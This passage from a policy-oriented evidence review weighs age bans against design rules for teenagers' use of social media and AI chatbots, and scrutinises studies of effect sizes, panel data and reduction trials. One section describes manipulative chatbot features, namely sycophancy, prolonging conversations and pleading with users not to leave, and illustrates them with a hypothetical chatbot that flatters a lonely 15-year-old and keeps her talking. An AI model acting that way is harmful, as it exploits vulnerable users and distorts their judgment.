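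Another reply is that the sceptics apply their standards selectively. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, Paloma Llaneza, a Spanish lawyer, makes this point about the review by Lind, Schueller and Odgers. The three dismiss the experiments as support for bans because no minors took part, but use the same experiments to argue that restriction does little. One of the three said that 40% of the experiments found harm or no effect from restriction, which implies that most found some benefit. José César Perales, a psychologist who tends to agree with Odgers, calls their article an informed opinion piece, not a rigorous review.

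Llaneza also objects to the reviewers' ties to industry. Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee on youth and families, and Schueller advises Headspace, a digital mental health company. Mansfield and colleagues also declare that Przybylski and a co-author contribute, with no promise of payment, to a research project between the Center for Open Science and Meta. These ties are a reason to check the arguments closely, but they don't make screen-time surveys more reliable.

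The sceptics have a good answer to the claim that age limits are scientifically proven to work, but a weaker one to the argument that the risk is plausible, the restriction has few drawbacks and the government can test it as it goes. To answer that argument, they have to show that the restriction has serious drawbacks.

### What teenagers could lose

Some teenagers use chatbots for support that they don't get elsewhere. In a 2025 US survey of more than 1,000 people aged 12 to 21, 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it at least somewhat helpful, according to Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice*. These ratings don't show that the advice improved anyone's mental health, and people also like advice that flatters them. But the survey does suggest that teenagers may lose something when a chatbot refuses to talk to them.

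Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier judged likely to be from teenagers. Users described finding comfort, exploring who they were and practising difficult conversations. Some felt that age restrictions took away a way to cope. Others described dependence, neglected schoolwork and chatbots that turned romantic against their wishes. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the sample can't show how common these experiences are.

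Age rules could also limit teenagers' access to information. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, argues that if a law tells companies to prevent "harm" without defining it, they will protect themselves by blocking too much, including useful answers about eating disorders, suicide and sexuality. ITIF calls itself independent and nonpartisan. Technology companies have been among its funders, although the report doesn't list them.

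Civil-liberties groups add that age rules reduce everyone's privacy. In Spichak (2026), *How Social Media and Chatbot Bans Could Backfire*, David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says that companies will have to collect more information from users of every age, and that firms with age-estimation technology have already had data breaches. Clements (2026) objects in *We are giving Big Tech what they want* that bans seem to give even more biometric and official data to companies that have already proved untrustworthy.

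How much privacy people lose depends on how a service checks age. Suppose a service has ten million users, one million of them minors. If it demands identity documents, nine million adults must hand theirs over so that the company can identify the minors. If it uses age prediction and wrongly flags 5% of adults, only 450,000 adults have to prove their age, but the company has to analyse the behaviour of all ten million users.

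Teenagers may also want privacy from their parents. ITIF criticises a Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, that would collect logs of children's conversations. A gay teenager with hostile parents could be worse off with such a log than with no chatbot.

Other losses apply mainly to social media. *Social media bans fail Black youth as a long-term solution* (Stewart, 2026) argues that Black teenagers often rely on the platforms for news and community support. A chatbot can explain the news, but it can't introduce a teenager to other people in the same position. A narrow rule, such as OpenAI's ban on romantic roleplay, takes away far less, but enforcing it still requires some way to tell who is a minor.

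ITIF proposes a "child flag" to avoid that problem. A parent marks a device as a child's when setting it up, and the device passes that signal to apps and websites, which block age-restricted material. Adults would not have to prove anything. This is still an age rule, but one that parents switch on. It would not protect children whose parents never set the flag, and some of those children probably need protection most.

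### Changing the product

If the harm comes from particular features, a company could remove them and leave most of the benefits intact. JCOTS recommends that Virginia's lawmakers target design features instead of content and protect users of every age from the most extreme harms. The features it lists include these:

- **Flattery**, or *sycophancy*, is a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It results partly from training on people's ratings of a model's answers.
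- **Prolonging the conversation** includes ending replies with another question or a teaser, so that users stay longer than they meant to.
- **A human-like manner** includes expressions of feeling and a consistent personality.
- **Making it hard to leave** includes replies such as "I'll miss you" when a user says goodbye.

The features can reinforce each other. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot at midnight that her friends have dropped her. The chatbot agrees that they are cruel, tells her it would never leave, and responds to her goodnight by asking what she would like to say to them. A chatbot without these features could still be kind to her. It might also ask how her friends see the quarrel, and it would let the conversation end when she said goodnight.

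Design rules can also cover products that a rule about "companions" would miss. In a 2025 British survey of teenagers' use of AI companions, reported by JCOTS, ChatGPT was the favourite, at 78%.

When the UK announced its plans in June 2026, two researchers in Oxford's psychiatry department made a similar case in the university's *Expert Comment*. Discussing the social media ban, Holly Bear, who studies adolescent mental health, said an age limit changes when children arrive on a platform but not what they find there. Madeline Reinecke, a moral psychologist, argued that age gates may take choices away from young people without giving companies a reason to design better products.

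In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro ethics institute, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues base their advice partly on sessions with a panel of young people. The panel thought AI romance could be harmful but was unlikely in their own lives. They worried more about relying on AI for emotional support, trusting answers that only sound expert, and losing skills by using AI habitually. Many said they turned to AI because it felt less risky than talking to a parent, teacher or doctor.

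The group recommended that the government prioritise restricting human-like and engagement-maximising features in AI systems used by under-16s, whether or not the systems offer romance. It also wanted the government to encourage developers to involve young people at every stage. But the panel members were aged 16 to 24, so the restrictions would not apply to any of them. The Canadian participants in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI*, by contrast, recommended standardised age verification as well as less flattering chatbots.

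### The age line comes back

The Oxford researchers criticise age limits but still support two. Their own proposal applies to under-16s, and they call the UK's minimum age of 18 for romantic chatbots "a reasonable step". They are uneasy about the second limit because a British 17-year-old may legally have sex with a person but could not roleplay a romance with a chatbot. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, likewise treats a chatbot's human-like manner as something designers can adjust to reduce risk, but sets "non-negotiable" limits for minors.

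A design rule for under-16s requires the company to know who is under 16, so the privacy objections to age checks apply to it too. A rule for everybody avoids the checks, but it takes a warm, chatty companion away from adults who want one. JCOTS favours protective defaults with options for users who prefer something else. That suits adults well, but a 14-year-old can also change a setting that is open to everyone.

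### Is a design rule enough?

Supporters of age limits doubt that redesign can fix every product. An app that sells an artificial girlfriend would have little left to offer if its makers removed the affection. In his 2026 talk *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*, Haidt includes "Beware of artificial relationships for minors" among his principles, which places the danger in the relationship itself rather than in the features that strengthen it. Regular reminders that a chatbot is an AI may also do little to weaken attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users who knew their companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief.

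Design changes are also hard to enforce. JCOTS judges that social media companies' voluntary promises were largely ineffective, and a chatbot company that earns more when people talk longer is similarly tempted to break its own. A law could require the changes, but a regulator can check a birthdate more easily than it can measure a chatbot's warmth. ITIF, which opposes both bans and rules on sycophancy, points to a California bill against "excessively sycophantic" replies and asks where politeness would end and flattery begin.

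ITIF's other argument is much weaker. ITIF cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred flattering models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that lawmakers should not regulate flattery. But that preference is why people worry about flattery. A teenager who wants to stop eating, for example, may prefer a chatbot that calls it a good idea.

The evidence for changing the design is not much stronger than the evidence for age rules. The better argument for design changes is that they do less harm if they turn out to be useless. Hardly anybody loses anything if a company needlessly stops its chatbot from pleading with users to stay, but a government ban that doesn't help teenagers still keeps them from a useful service for years.

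Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would combine age rules with design changes. Spichak reports that it would restrict young people's access to social media but let a new commission exempt platforms that meet safety criteria. The exemption would give companies a reason to improve their designs, which Reinecke says age gates fail to do. The commission would not exist until 18 months after the bill passed, and Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, doubts that a court would punish a company for failing to meet a standard that nobody had written yet.

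## How large the measured effects are

Some of the best-known numbers on both sides come from the same British teenagers. The Millennium Cohort Study follows children born in the UK around the end of 2000, and it asked them about their screen use and feelings at about age 14. One team used these answers and two American surveys to conclude that digital technology explains at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Another team used only the British answers and found signs of clinically relevant depression in 38% of heavy social media users and 12% of light users. Both teams calculated correctly, but they chose different activities, outcomes and units, and much of the argument about size is about those choices.

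### Where the 0.4% comes from

Amy Orben, a psychologist now at Cambridge, published the 0.4% figure with Andrew Przybylski in 2019. According to Orben's *Improving Transparency*, the three surveys covered 355,358 teenagers, most of them aged 12 to 18, between 2007 and 2016.

Surveys of this kind leave a researcher with many decisions. She can count hours of television, gaming or social media. She can measure well-being with one question or the average of twelve, and she can adjust for family background or not. Each decision is defensible, but someone who tries several versions and publishes the most striking one can make a fluke look solid. *Specification-curve analysis* runs a large set of defensible versions and reports them all:

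1. List the defensible combinations of decisions. Orben counted 372 for one American survey, 40,966 for the other and about 604 million for the British cohort, from which she took a partly random selection of 20,004.
2. Run each version and line up the results from the most negative to the most positive. The median, or middle result, is the overall estimate.
3. Check whether chance could produce that estimate. Orben altered the data so that technology and well-being were unrelated, drew 500 random samples and repeated the analysis on each.
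4. Put other parts of teenagers' lives, such as bullying or breakfast, through the same procedure for comparison. Orben added this step herself.

The median associations, which can be read much like correlations, were −0.035 and −0.005 in the American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. None of the 500 altered samples produced a median as large as the real one in any of the surveys, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. In one American survey, bullying was associated with well-being more than four times as strongly as technology use was, and eating potatoes had almost as negative an association as technology use.

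The comparison with potatoes shows how small the correlation is, but it is a poor guide to harm. A correlation of that size could reflect a real cause or something else, such as family income.

The "at most 0.4%" figure is the median for the British cohort, which had the highest median of the three surveys, and some versions of the analysis gave more. Hours of social media alone explained a median of 0.9% in that cohort. About half the British versions used parents' answers about their child, which showed almost no association, while the teenagers' own answers showed one of −0.046. Parents may not notice that a child is miserable. Or gloomy teenagers may overstate both their hours and their unhappiness, which would create a correlation that doesn't appear in their parents' answers. Orben leans towards the second kind of explanation.

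Przybylski defended the emphasis on variance in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* by saying that he could not predict a teenager's well-being very well from how long they spent on devices. That is true, and it would still be true if the figure were 4%. But a government needs to know how many fewer teenagers in total would be unwell under a different rule, and the share of variance is a poor way to express that.

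### The dispute over blending

Haidt and Rausch think the small numbers come from "blending", or averaging over groups, technologies and outcomes that behave differently. They cite a reanalysis, co-written by Haidt, of the same three surveys. The team first reproduced the original results, then separated social media from television and other screens, separated girls from boys, gave each well-being scale equal weight, and dropped controls that social media might affect. After these changes, the median association between social media use and mental health among girls was between −0.11 and −0.24, or roughly 1% to 6% of the variance.

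Dropping the controls is the hardest of the four changes to judge. Suppose a girl stays on Instagram until one in the morning, quarrels with her parents about it and becomes depressed. Researchers who adjust for closeness to parents, as Orben did, remove part of the harm they are trying to measure. But if the quarrels came first and led to both the scrolling and the depression, researchers who don't adjust will attribute to Instagram an effect of the quarrels. They can't distinguish these cases with a survey taken at one time. The choice matters a lot, because Orben's full set of controls cut the median association in the British cohort from −0.068 to −0.005.

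The same dispute surrounds a 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, which the National Academies cited prominently in the report that Mark Zuckerberg took to the Senate. Its headline correlation between social media use and overall well-being was 0.01, practically zero, but Haidt and Rausch point out that the correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. The overall measure combined depression and anxiety with pleasure, a sense of purpose and social well-being. If heavy users are somewhat more depressed but also feel somewhat closer to other people, the two associations can cancel out.

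I think Haidt and Rausch are right that a pooled score is the wrong measure for most of the rules in question. A limit on self-harm content should depend on evidence about self-harm, and a gain in friendship doesn't weaken that evidence. The gain matters for a ban on the whole service, because the ban would remove it.

Splitting the data can mislead, because anyone who does it often enough will find a group with a large association. Orben gives the example of a 2017 paper led by the psychologist Jean Twenge, which combined parts of two questionnaires into a new well-being scale. The resulting association with social media was more negative than almost nine in ten of the alternatives. Researchers can best guard against this by naming the group and the outcome before looking at the data. They can now do so for the hypothesis that social media is linked to depression in girls, so new studies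 can test it fairly.

Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, used the narrower categories throughout. They studied 10,904 14-year-olds from the British cohort, which makes the contrast with Orben especially clear:

| Choice | Orben, British data | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Television, games, internet, social media, owning a computer | Social media |
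| Outcome | Many aspects of well-being and behaviour, reported by teenagers or parents | Depressive symptoms, reported by teenagers |
| Comparison | A straight line through all levels of use | Separate bands of daily hours |
| Unit | Share of variance | Percentage difference in symptom scores |

Girls who used social media for five or more hours a day had symptom scores 50% higher than girls who used it for one to three hours. Among boys, the difference was 35%. The 38% and 12% come from an announcement by the research institute ISER, *Depression links with social media twice as high among girls*. Part of the gap between them is probably a difference between the sexes, because about a quarter of the girls were heavy users but only a tenth of the boys, and girls report more depression anyway. Among girls alone, Haidt and Rausch put the risk of depression for those who used social media more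 than five hours a day at 2.65 times the risk for those who used it less than one hour. That ratio is still large, about the same as the one for girls who sleep less than seven hours a night, but it compares only the two ends of the range.

### One correlation in several units

Even when researchers agree on the group and the outcome, the same result can look large or small depending on the unit used to report it. Hancock's correlation of 0.13 between social media use and depression is an example, assuming that scores on both follow a bell curve.

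1. The square of 0.13 is about 0.017, so use explains 1.7% of the variance in depression.
2. Compare teenagers whose use is one SD above average with teenagers whose use is one SD below. They are two SDs apart in use, so their average depression scores differ by 2 × 0.13, or 0.26 SD.
3. Suppose 15% of the lighter users score above a clinical cut-off. On a bell curve, that puts the cut-off 1.04 SD above the lighter users' average.
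4. The heavier users' average is 0.26 SD higher, so the cut-off is only 0.78 SD above it. About 22% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

From the same correlation, a critic can therefore say that social media explains less than 2% of depression, and a campaigner can say that heavy users are almost 50% more likely to be depressed.

Social media causes all seven extra cases per 100 only if the whole correlation is causal. If loneliness or trouble at home explains half of it, social media accounts for a shift of 0.13 SD, which raises the share from 15% to about 18%. If those factors explain all of it, cutting use would prevent no cases. Converting a correlation into cases makes it easier to picture but adds no evidence about causes. Even if the whole correlation is causal, a rule would have to turn heavy users into light ones to prevent all seven cases, and few rules are likely to change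 behaviour that much.

Haidt and Rausch extrapolate more boldly from another meta-analysis, in which each extra daily hour of social media was associated with 13% higher odds of depression. (Odds are the number of people affected divided by the number unaffected.) They calculate that the average American teenager, who uses social media for about five hours a day, has a risk of depression more than 50% higher than one who uses it little or not at all. If 15 in 100 light users are depressed, raising the odds by 13% five times would bring the figure to about 25 in 100. The calculation assumes that each extra hour raises the odds by the same proportion.

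### Six more in every hundred

Data from Melbourne cast some doubt on that assumption. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) studied 1,195 pupils who had answered yearly surveys since they were about nine. They compared each pupil's daily social media use between the ages of 12 and 18 with their mental health a year later, adjusting for earlier depression and anxiety, bullying, parental support, sleep, exercise and earlier use.

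Teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 than those who used it for less than an hour. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.7 to 9.9. The published figures imply roughly 28 cases per 100 heavier users and 22 per 100 lighter users, a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. Vijayakumar and colleagues call the increase small, but it would still mean about six more teenagers with high symptoms in every 100 heavier users if the adjustments had removed all the confounding.

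Nearly all the increase in depression came above two hours. The difference between less than one hour and one to two hours was under 1 per 100. Most of the increase in poor well-being, however, had already appeared at one to two hours. Anxiety and self-harm showed no clear overall pattern.

Whether the association looks stronger in boys or girls depends on the unit. Heavier use was associated with a 49% higher risk of depressive symptoms in boys and a 22% higher risk in girls. That was 5.8 extra cases per 100 boys and 6.7 per 100 girls. Fewer boys had high symptoms to begin with, so a similar number of extra cases was a larger percentage increase.

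This is better evidence than a single survey because the social media use came before the outcome. But Vijayakumar and colleagues could not exclude other confounders or reverse causation, and they had to estimate at least one missing answer for almost four in five participants. They also combined teenagers who never used social media with those who used it for up to an hour. The study is therefore more informative about cutting heavy use than about banning accounts, and they describe this as an important limit on its relevance to age rules.

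### What an average hides

*Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) analysed a 2022 survey of more than 270,000 pupils in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as use increased. *Happiness and social media* (2026) reports that in Western Europe, girls who used it for more than seven hours scored almost a point lower out of ten. An average gap of that size could mean that every girl was about one point less satisfied, or that one in five was about five points less satisfied and the rest were unaffected. The second would be far more worrying and would call for a different remedy.

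Heavy users in the same survey may be a mixed group. The heaviest users were more likely than light users to give their lives the top score of 10, but also more likely to give a score of 4 or less (World Happiness Report, 2026). This pattern was especially clear among boys.

To see how individuals differ, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) asked 479 Dutch teenagers aged 14 to 18 to fill in a short diary every evening for 100 days, and collected 44,211 entries. The teenagers reported their minutes on the three platforms they used most, and rated from 0 to 100 how happy they had felt that day, how satisfied with themselves and how close to their friends.

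The team then compared each teenager's heavier days with their lighter days. On average, heavier days were slightly worse on all three ratings, with associations between −0.06 and −0.09. For 60% of the teenagers, the association was negative on at least two ratings and positive on none. Van der Wal and colleagues concluded that social media contributes to mental health problems in most adolescents.

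That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Judging by the spread of the answers, teenagers rated their happiness roughly one point lower out of 100 on days when they used social media for about an hour and a half more than usual. The researchers counted an association as negative if it was below −0.05, which corresponds to a drop of less than one point for the same extra time. The average was already below −0.05, so most teenagers would have counted as negatively affected even if social media had affected all of them equally and very slightly. The ratings also measured ordinary daily moods, not mental illness.

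Comparing a teenager's days with each other rules out explanations such as family, temperament and income, which hardly change between Tuesday and Wednesday and so can't explain why Wednesday was worse. A quarrel at school still could, because the teenagers reported their use and mood on the same evening, and the researchers adjusted for the previous day's ratings but not for that day's events. Similarly, someone who is ill in bed will probably both scroll more and feel worse. The diaries also don't show whether small daily dips in mood add up to anything over a year.

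The percentages also depend on the method. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 28% of teenagers showed a negative effect on well-being, 26% a positive one, and the rest almost none. It asked teenagers several times a day about the past hour and covered only Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp. The 100-day study found differences between platforms that combining them would have hidden. More time on TikTok, YouTube or Instagram was associated with worse ratings, while more time on WhatsApp or Snapchat was associated with feeling closer to friends.

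Most of these studies also provide little evidence about teenagers who are already ill, because most participants are healthy. Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, including Orben and Przybylski, addressed this gap in *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (2025), using a national sample of 3,340 people aged 11 to 19 in England. Clinical raters had assessed each participant for specific conditions, which is more reliable than a questionnaire cut-off because a teenager can score high during one bad fortnight without having a disorder.

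Participants with a mental health condition spent more time on social media than those without one. Participants with anxiety, depression or similar conditions also compared themselves with others more, and likes and comments affected their mood more. Those with conditions like attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) differed from healthy participants only in the time they spent. Fassi's team collected all the data at one time, so the results don't show whether comparing themselves with others makes teenagers anxious or being anxious makes them compare themselves more.

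### What size can and cannot settle

These correlations could all understate the effect of social media. Haidt has argued on After Babel that it changed life for a whole generation, including those who stayed off it. If classmates stop meeting after school because most of them are on Instagram, a girl without an account loses that time with them too. A survey that compares her with her classmates may find no difference, even though all of them are worse off. The argument is plausible, but the correlations can't support it, and testing it requires comparing places or periods.

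A small average effect can still matter if it is causal and reaches enough people. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, makes this point about an effect of 0.09 SD, which many scholars would call trivial. If 15% of teenagers were above a clinical cut-off to begin with, a shift of 0.09 SD would raise that to about 17%, or some 22,000 more in every million teenagers. So the fact that an effect explains less than 1% of the variance is not enough reason to dismiss a restriction. But a restriction would also affect all million teenagers, so its drawbacks would add up in the same way.

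Nearly all of these figures relate total hours to mood, so a company or a lawmaker cannot use them to decide which content to restrict. Counting the hours more accurately would not solve this. Marano, Lisci and colleagues (2025), in *Connected but at Risk*, cite a diary study that used phones' own records and found no consistent link between screen time and body dissatisfaction. They suspect that total time is too crude to capture the risky parts of use.

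## Whether digital media cause the harm

Heavy users of social media are more depressed on average than light users, but confounding or reverse causation could explain the difference. Surveys that follow the same teenagers for years can rule out some of these explanations. Randomised trials can rule out more, but nearly all have tested short breaks from social media in adults. Natural experiments can measure what happens when a whole town or college goes online, if certain assumptions hold.

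### Following the same teenagers

Suppose Anna spends four hours a day on social media and Beth spends one, and Anna is more depressed than Beth every year. This is a *between-person* difference, and any lasting difference between the girls, such as their genes or their parents' income, could explain it. Now suppose Anna goes up to six hours one autumn and is more depressed than usual the next autumn. This is a *within-person* change, like the daily ones in the Dutch diary study, so lasting differences between the girls can't explain it.

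To separate the two, researchers often use a *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*. In outline, it works like this:

1. Ask the same teenagers about their use and their symptoms at least three times.
2. Estimate each teenager's usual level of both.
3. Work out how far above or below her own usual level she was each time.
4. Test whether unusually high use in one year predicts unusually high symptoms in the next, allowing for her symptoms in the first year.
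5. Run the same test in the other direction.

As with the diaries, the model can't rule out causes that come and go, such as a quarrel with friends that lasts all year.

Two large studies used this model and reached different conclusions. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows American children from the age of 9 or 10. Haidt and Rausch cite the paper as evidence of harm. *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) studied pupils in Greater Manchester and found no effect.

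| | Nagata and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11,876 | 25,629 |
| Average age at the start | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| Surveys | Four, a year apart, from 2016 to 2022 | Three, in the autumns of 2021 to 2023 |
| Who reported symptoms | A parent or other caregiver | The pupil |
| Link between usual use and usual symptoms | −0.01 | 0.27 for girls, 0.12 for boys |
| Higher use than usual, then symptoms a year later | 0.03, 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years | −0.01 for girls, −0.03 and 0.00 for boys |

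A coefficient of 0.09 means that when a child's use was one SD above her own usual level, her symptoms a year later were about 0.09 SD above their usual level. The American coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 are unlikely to be due to chance. The coefficient of 0.03 and all the Manchester coefficients in the last row are compatible with zero.

The results are nearly opposite. In Manchester, heavy users had more symptoms, but a change in use did not predict symptoms a year later. In the American data, a change in use did predict symptoms, but children who used more overall were not more depressed overall. The difference may be partly due to who answered the questions. In the Millennium Cohort Study, too, teenagers' own answers showed a link, while their parents' answers showed almost none.

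The American children also used much less social media, averaging seven minutes a day at the start and a little over an hour three years later, whereas the Manchester pupils were already using it for several hours. The American study is therefore mostly about children starting to use social media, and the first hour of daily use may matter more than the sixth. If so, the result would support a minimum age more than a time limit for 15-year-olds. But much of the last American survey fell during the pandemic, which could have affected both screen time and mood, and the ABCD researchers changed how they asked about hours halfway through.

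The two teams also judged effect size differently. Both cite a review of psychology studies in which the median coefficient of this kind was 0.07, so Nagata and colleagues call their effects medium. Cheng and colleagues treat anything below 0.10 as probably meaningless, because even unrelated measures can correlate that much in very large surveys. By that standard, the American study probably found no meaningful effect either.

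The Manchester result is fairly precise. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for girls, an extra hour a day would raise symptoms a year later by about 0.014 SD, and five extra hours by 0.07 SD. But this applies only to effects that last a year. Girls tended to have more symptoms than usual during periods when they used social media more than usual. The correlation was 0.20 in the first autumn but almost zero by the third. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* gives the example of a teenager who spends the spring comparing herself with others, unfollows the accounts that upset her and feels better by autumn. A yearly survey would miss her bad spring. The same article criticises two of the Manchester researchers for writing afterwards that a ban for under-16s was unlikely to affect mental health in the long term. Their study measured hours of use and did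 not test a ban.

Neither study suggests that depression leads teenagers to use more social media a year later. That weakens Odgers's argument that links over time run mainly from poor mental health to heavier use. But Haidt and Rausch also go too far when they call the evidence from such studies "clear and consistent". They mention the Manchester study only in a note, because it appeared while they were finishing their chapter. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study that used the same type of model and found no link in either direction. They also cite a Dutch study in which the amount of use did not predict mental health a year later, but problematic use, meaning use that a teenager struggles to control, predicted worse mental health.

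*Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms* (Remondi, La Tona et al., 2026) reports that problematic use and emotional symptoms each predict the other. A teenager who can't stop scrolling is probably already in some distress, so it is hard to base a time limit on these results.

### What happens when people cut down

In a typical trial, Davis and Goldfield recruited 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 and asked a randomly chosen group to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Haidt and Rausch report that this group ended up less depressed and anxious and slept better than the people who carried on as usual.

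Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments in 2024. The average benefit of less social media was 0.088 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). Because the interval included zero, Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermined the claim that cutting down would improve teenagers' mental health. This conclusion is too strong, because the interval also included a benefit of almost 0.2 standard deviations.

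After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024) objects that Ferguson combined very different studies. Seven of the 27 did not ask anyone to cut down on social media, and most of those seven exposed people to it in a laboratory for 5 to 30 minutes. *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) removed these seven and grouped the rest by how long the restriction lasted. Restrictions of less than a week left people 0.175 SD worse off, while restrictions of a week or more left them 0.156 SD better off.

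After Babel attributes this pattern to withdrawal, arguing that heavy users feel irritable and low for the first few days after quitting, as smokers do, and benefit later. This is plausible, but it means that feeling worse after quitting counts as evidence of harm, just as feeling better does. Someone who quits for a day may instead feel worse because she misses her friends. A month-long trial with daily questions about cravings, loneliness and mood would help to decide between these explanations. The evidence for the pattern itself is also weak, since After Babel counted only four trials shorter than a week.

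*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and found an average improvement in well-being of 0.17 SD. It found no consistent difference between short and long restrictions. Haidt and Rausch quote the paper's estimates of 0.19 SD for depression and 0.28 SD for anxiety, which leave out some problematic trials. With every trial included, the estimates are 0.22 SD for depression and 0.17 SD for anxiety, so the anxiety estimate depends heavily on which trials are included. Burnell's team calls the overall evidence weak support for restricting social media.

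Haidt and Rausch draw a much bolder conclusion from the same meta-analysis. They take a common well-being scale on which the average score is 51, the SD is 7 and a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.6% of people score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 SD, only about 5% would score that low, so the number of probable cases would fall by a third. The arithmetic is right, but they assume that the people closest to depression gain as much as everyone else and that the whole 0.22 SD comes from using less social media.

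A 2026 review, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, covered 35 trials with 7,160 participants and found improvements of 0.22 SD for depression and 0.19 SD for anxiety. Longer restrictions had larger effects on depression, which fits the withdrawal account better than Burnell's results do. The two meta-analyses probably share many trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For several outcomes, the trials' results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe the effect of any particular restriction well.

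The effects were much smaller in two large experiments before the 2020 US election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left it for only the first week. Staying off for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. If 15 in 100 people would otherwise be above a clinical cut-off, an improvement of this size would reduce that to about 14, while an improvement of 0.2 SD would reduce it to about 11. The effects may have been small partly because participants could move to other apps. The comparison group had also had a week off, and any lasting benefit from that week would shrink the difference between the groups.

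### Why the trials may mislead

Studies that ask people to quit social media can't use a placebo, as drug trials can, because participants know whether they have quit. People who have heard for years that social media is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. This *expectancy effect* is a serious problem when the only outcome is participants' reports of their own mood. José César Perales, the psychologist who broadly agrees with Odgers, raises it in his comments to Science Media Centre Spain. Expectations probably don't explain everything, though, because people who quit for a day or two reported feeling worse on average.

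The other main worry is *publication bias*, which arises when researchers or journals publish striking results and leave dull ones unpublished. Suppose 100 teams each run a trial with 60 people, and the true benefit of quitting is 0.05 SD. By chance, about 28 of the teams will find a benefit above 0.2 SD. If only those 28 publish, a meta-analysis will find an average benefit of about 0.36 SD, seven times the true one. Actual publication bias is clearly not that strong, because many trials that found no benefit have been published. But a weaker bias could help explain why the large deactivation experiments found a much smaller benefit than the average small trial.

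A company can create the opposite bias by withholding evidence of harm. In 2020 Meta and the research firm Nielsen ran an experiment called Project Mercury, in which randomly selected users left Facebook for a week. According to documents that emerged in a lawsuit in November 2025, Meta wrote in its summary that these users "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison". Meta then stopped the work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company.

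This is the expectancy objection. It is reasonable, but it was a reason to run a better trial, and Meta instead called off further work. One staff member compared burying the results to the behaviour of tobacco companies. Platformer notes that Meta has said the court documents rely on cherry-picked quotes. The passages that Haidt and Rausch quote don't give the size of the effect, so Project Mercury adds more to the case against Meta's conduct than to estimates of how much social media harms people.

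Judging by the trials, using less social media for a few weeks probably makes the average young adult feel slightly better. The benefit is probably below 0.2 standard deviations and could be closer to 0.05. Because the trials limited time or access, they provide almost no evidence about content restrictions.

### Hardly any of the trials included minors

Lind, Schueller and Odgers looked for every randomised trial of restricting social media and found 40. None included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*, and the few participants under 18 were probably university students. The average restriction lasted about 16 days. Eight trials found no effect, and eight found that people felt worse in some way, such as lonelier.

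Counting trials in this way is crude, because a small trial that misses a real benefit counts as a trial with no effect. Lind and her colleagues also point out that benefits tend to increase with age, which would weaken the case for a rule aimed at children. The deactivation experiments suggest that this pattern may depend on the platform. In an exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 accounted for the effect of deactivating Facebook, while women under 25 accounted for the effect of deactivating Instagram.

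Other critics fault the audit's methods. In comments to Science Media Centre Spain, the public health researcher Josep Maria Suelves says that it doesn't properly explain how the reviewers chose their studies, and that by accepting only randomised trials they ignored studies closer to real life. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist in Madrid, adds that a month may be long enough for young people to miss social media but too short for the benefits to appear. Neither criticism changes the main finding. Governments are restricting social media for 14-year-olds based on experiments with people who were 23 on average in Burnell's meta-analysis.

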